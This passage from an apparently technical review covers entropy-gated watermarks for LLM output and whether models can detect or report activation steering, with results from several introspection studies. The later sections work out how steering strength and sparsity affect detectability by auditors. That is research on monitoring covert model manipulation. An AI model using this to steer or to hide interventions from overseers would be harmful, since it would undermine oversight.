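| MBPP | 37.8 | 34.5 | 17.8 | 33.8 | 59.0 |
| DS-1000 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 15.2 | 23.7 | 38.4 |

SWEET detected at least twice as many of the watermarked programs, with a similar or smaller loss of working code. But raising the entropy threshold too far leaves too few tokens to count. The detector also has to run a language model to calculate each token's entropy, although Lee and colleagues report that it still worked without the original prompt or with a smaller model.

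The entropy gate makes little difference to detection in ordinary prose, which has more high-entropy tokens. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *From Trade-off to Synergy*, tested passages of about 200 tokens from two models on two datasets. Detectors identified at least 99% of passages with an ordinary green-list watermark and at least 98% of passages with SWEET.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method that also leaves tokens unchanged where the model is confident. The method's detector approximates a likelihood-ratio test on the uncertain tokens, much like the auditor's test above. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) points out that token entropy can understate how much freedom a model has over a whole sequence. According to the paper,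 methods that generate several complete sequences and choose among them are better suited to tasks that tightly constrain the wording.

### Uncertain wording or uncertain meaning?

A watermark should change the wording without changing the meaning, so the best places for it are uncertain positions where the likely tokens are near-synonyms. Wang, Ren and colleagues look for such positions with a second measure, semantic entropy. They group the 64 most likely tokens by similarity, add up the probabilities in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups. If four tokens each have probability 0.25, the token entropy is 1.39 nats. The semantic entropy is zero if all four belong to one group and 0.69 nats if they form two equal groups.

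They conclude that a watermark harms quality least where token entropy is high and semantic entropy is low. Their method adds a green-list bias where token entropy exceeds 1.0. Where semantic entropy is below 0.5, it applies a different watermark that changes how the software samples the token. With Llama-3-8B, the score on factual questions fell from 57.5 to 57.0, compared with 51.0 for the green-list watermark alone. The method still lowered the score on reasoning and coding by 12%, so using the two entropy measures doesn't preserve quality for every kind of text.

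Steering needs alternatives that differ in meaning, because even accurate guidance has no useful effect on a choice between synonyms. Watermarks work best at those choices, so their best positions are among the worst for steering, even though both methods may use an entropy threshold of about 1. Semantic entropy can also miss useful steering positions, because it groups words by meaning and similar words can have different consequences. It could easily group "2021" with "2024", but the choice of year changed the answer in Bigelow and colleagues' example.

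Even a harmless change of wording can affect later text. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a paragraph containing the answer to a question and compared their accuracy with and without a watermark. When each watermark was adjusted so that detectors caught 90% of marked text with 1% false positives, the ordinary green-list watermark lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and SWEET lowered it by 15.0. SWEET lowered accuracy slightly more than the ordinary watermark for all three models at all three levels of detectability tested.

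One possible reason is that SWEET marks fewer tokens, so each needs a stronger bias to reach the same detectability. The model can also be uncertain about a date or a name, and then the gate doesn't protect it. Removing the green-list bias from tokens that state facts reduced the loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the rest to earlier changes in wording, which reduced the model's attention to the paragraph with the answer. In their illustration, writing "session" instead of "meeting" makes the model more likely to get the date wrong. An entropy gate can't rule out this kind of error, because the harmful effect comes after the token it checked.

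### Can a model report that it is being steered?

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states, so the model may be able to report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. The injection was an ordinary steering vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported one.

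The models reported the injection before they had written anything unusual, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text. But the prompt had told them to expect one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that two open models detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when they were asked whether they noticed anything unusual, with no mention of injections, so a user's casual question is a poor test.

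Training can make detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts. The training data covered 500 concepts and included examples with random noise or no injection. On 121 new concepts, detection rates rose from 0–8% before training to 43–95.5% afterwards, with five of the seven models above 85%. The main test produced no false alarms on clean inputs, but a separate test of different injection positions with Gemma 2 9B had false-alarm rates of 4–6%.

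Each injection changed only one token position, usually the last token of the prompt, so sparsity alone does not prevent a trained model from detecting steering. But the model had to answer a question about the injection immediately afterwards, whereas an entropy gate would usually steer in the middle of a response.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could report steering that had already stopped. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, removed the steering vector, and then asked the model about the steering. The first turn's text was fixed, so the steering left a trace only in the key–value cache. Steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the model had no further explanation, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when it had a document explaining how a model might detect such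 a change.

The signal was much stronger in the model's later middle layers than in its final output, with the probability of "yes" approaching 100% in those layers. An auditor with access to the activations might therefore detect steering that the model's answer doesn't reveal. But the explanatory document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so auditors can't rely on the same prompt for every model.

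### What the model's answer is worth

A model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought may mean only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. Neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection when given a separate answer for each.

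A small model that answers "yes" when asked whether it is being steered may not have detected the steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This fully accounted for its apparent ability to detect steering.

Studies of larger models suggest that models' reports of intervention reflect more than a tendency to say "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that steering hardly changed answers to clear factual questions, but changed answers to some confusing ones by up to 26 percentage points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, by contrast, could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected, though never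 "cats" or "bread".

A model's "no" is also weak evidence that it wasn't steered. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma 3 27B's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The model seems to have had information about the injection that it usually didn't report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detectors were specific to vectors resembling those used in training, so a "no" from one of their models is little evidence against other kinds of steering.

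Detecting steering didn't help the trained models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Even without steering, the training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% and reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%.

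Some models occasionally resist steering even without such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that in 3.8% of cases it explicitly corrected itself while the steering continued, using phrases such as "wait, that's not right". A user might notice such a correction, but at that rate its absence is almost no evidence that the model isn't being steered.

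### Fewer but stronger pushes

Steering strength had a sharp effect on detection. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain this with a likelihood-ratio test on hidden states instead of tokens. If the natural variation in a hidden state is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio for an added vector $\alpha v$ is

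$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

A push is easier to detect when it is stronger or points in a direction where the hidden state normally varies little. The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions is half the square of the ratio of the push's strength to the hidden state's standard deviation in that direction, so doubling the strength quadruples the expected evidence.

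Steering fewer tokens more strongly could be easier to notice, but this is an inference, not an experimental result. For an ideal observer, if the variation at different tokens is independent, the total evidence is proportional to the intervention rate times the square of the strength. Compared with steering every token, steering half of them twice as strongly therefore doubles the evidence, while steering half of them only 20% more strongly reduces it by 28%.

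Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as the intervention rate falls. Sparse steering could be easier or harder to detect, depending on how much the strength rises. Replacing ten equally attended interventions with one takes ten times the strength by Zhu and Zhu's formula, which would give ten times the evidence. But a real model isn't an ideal observer, and steering has lasting effects on the cache that make the evidence at different tokens dependent.

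An experiment could settle this by steering a model in three ways: at high-entropy tokens, at random tokens and at every token, with the strengths adjusted so that each changes the model's behaviour by the same amount. Researchers would then compare how often the model reports each kind of steering and how much text an auditor needs to detect it.
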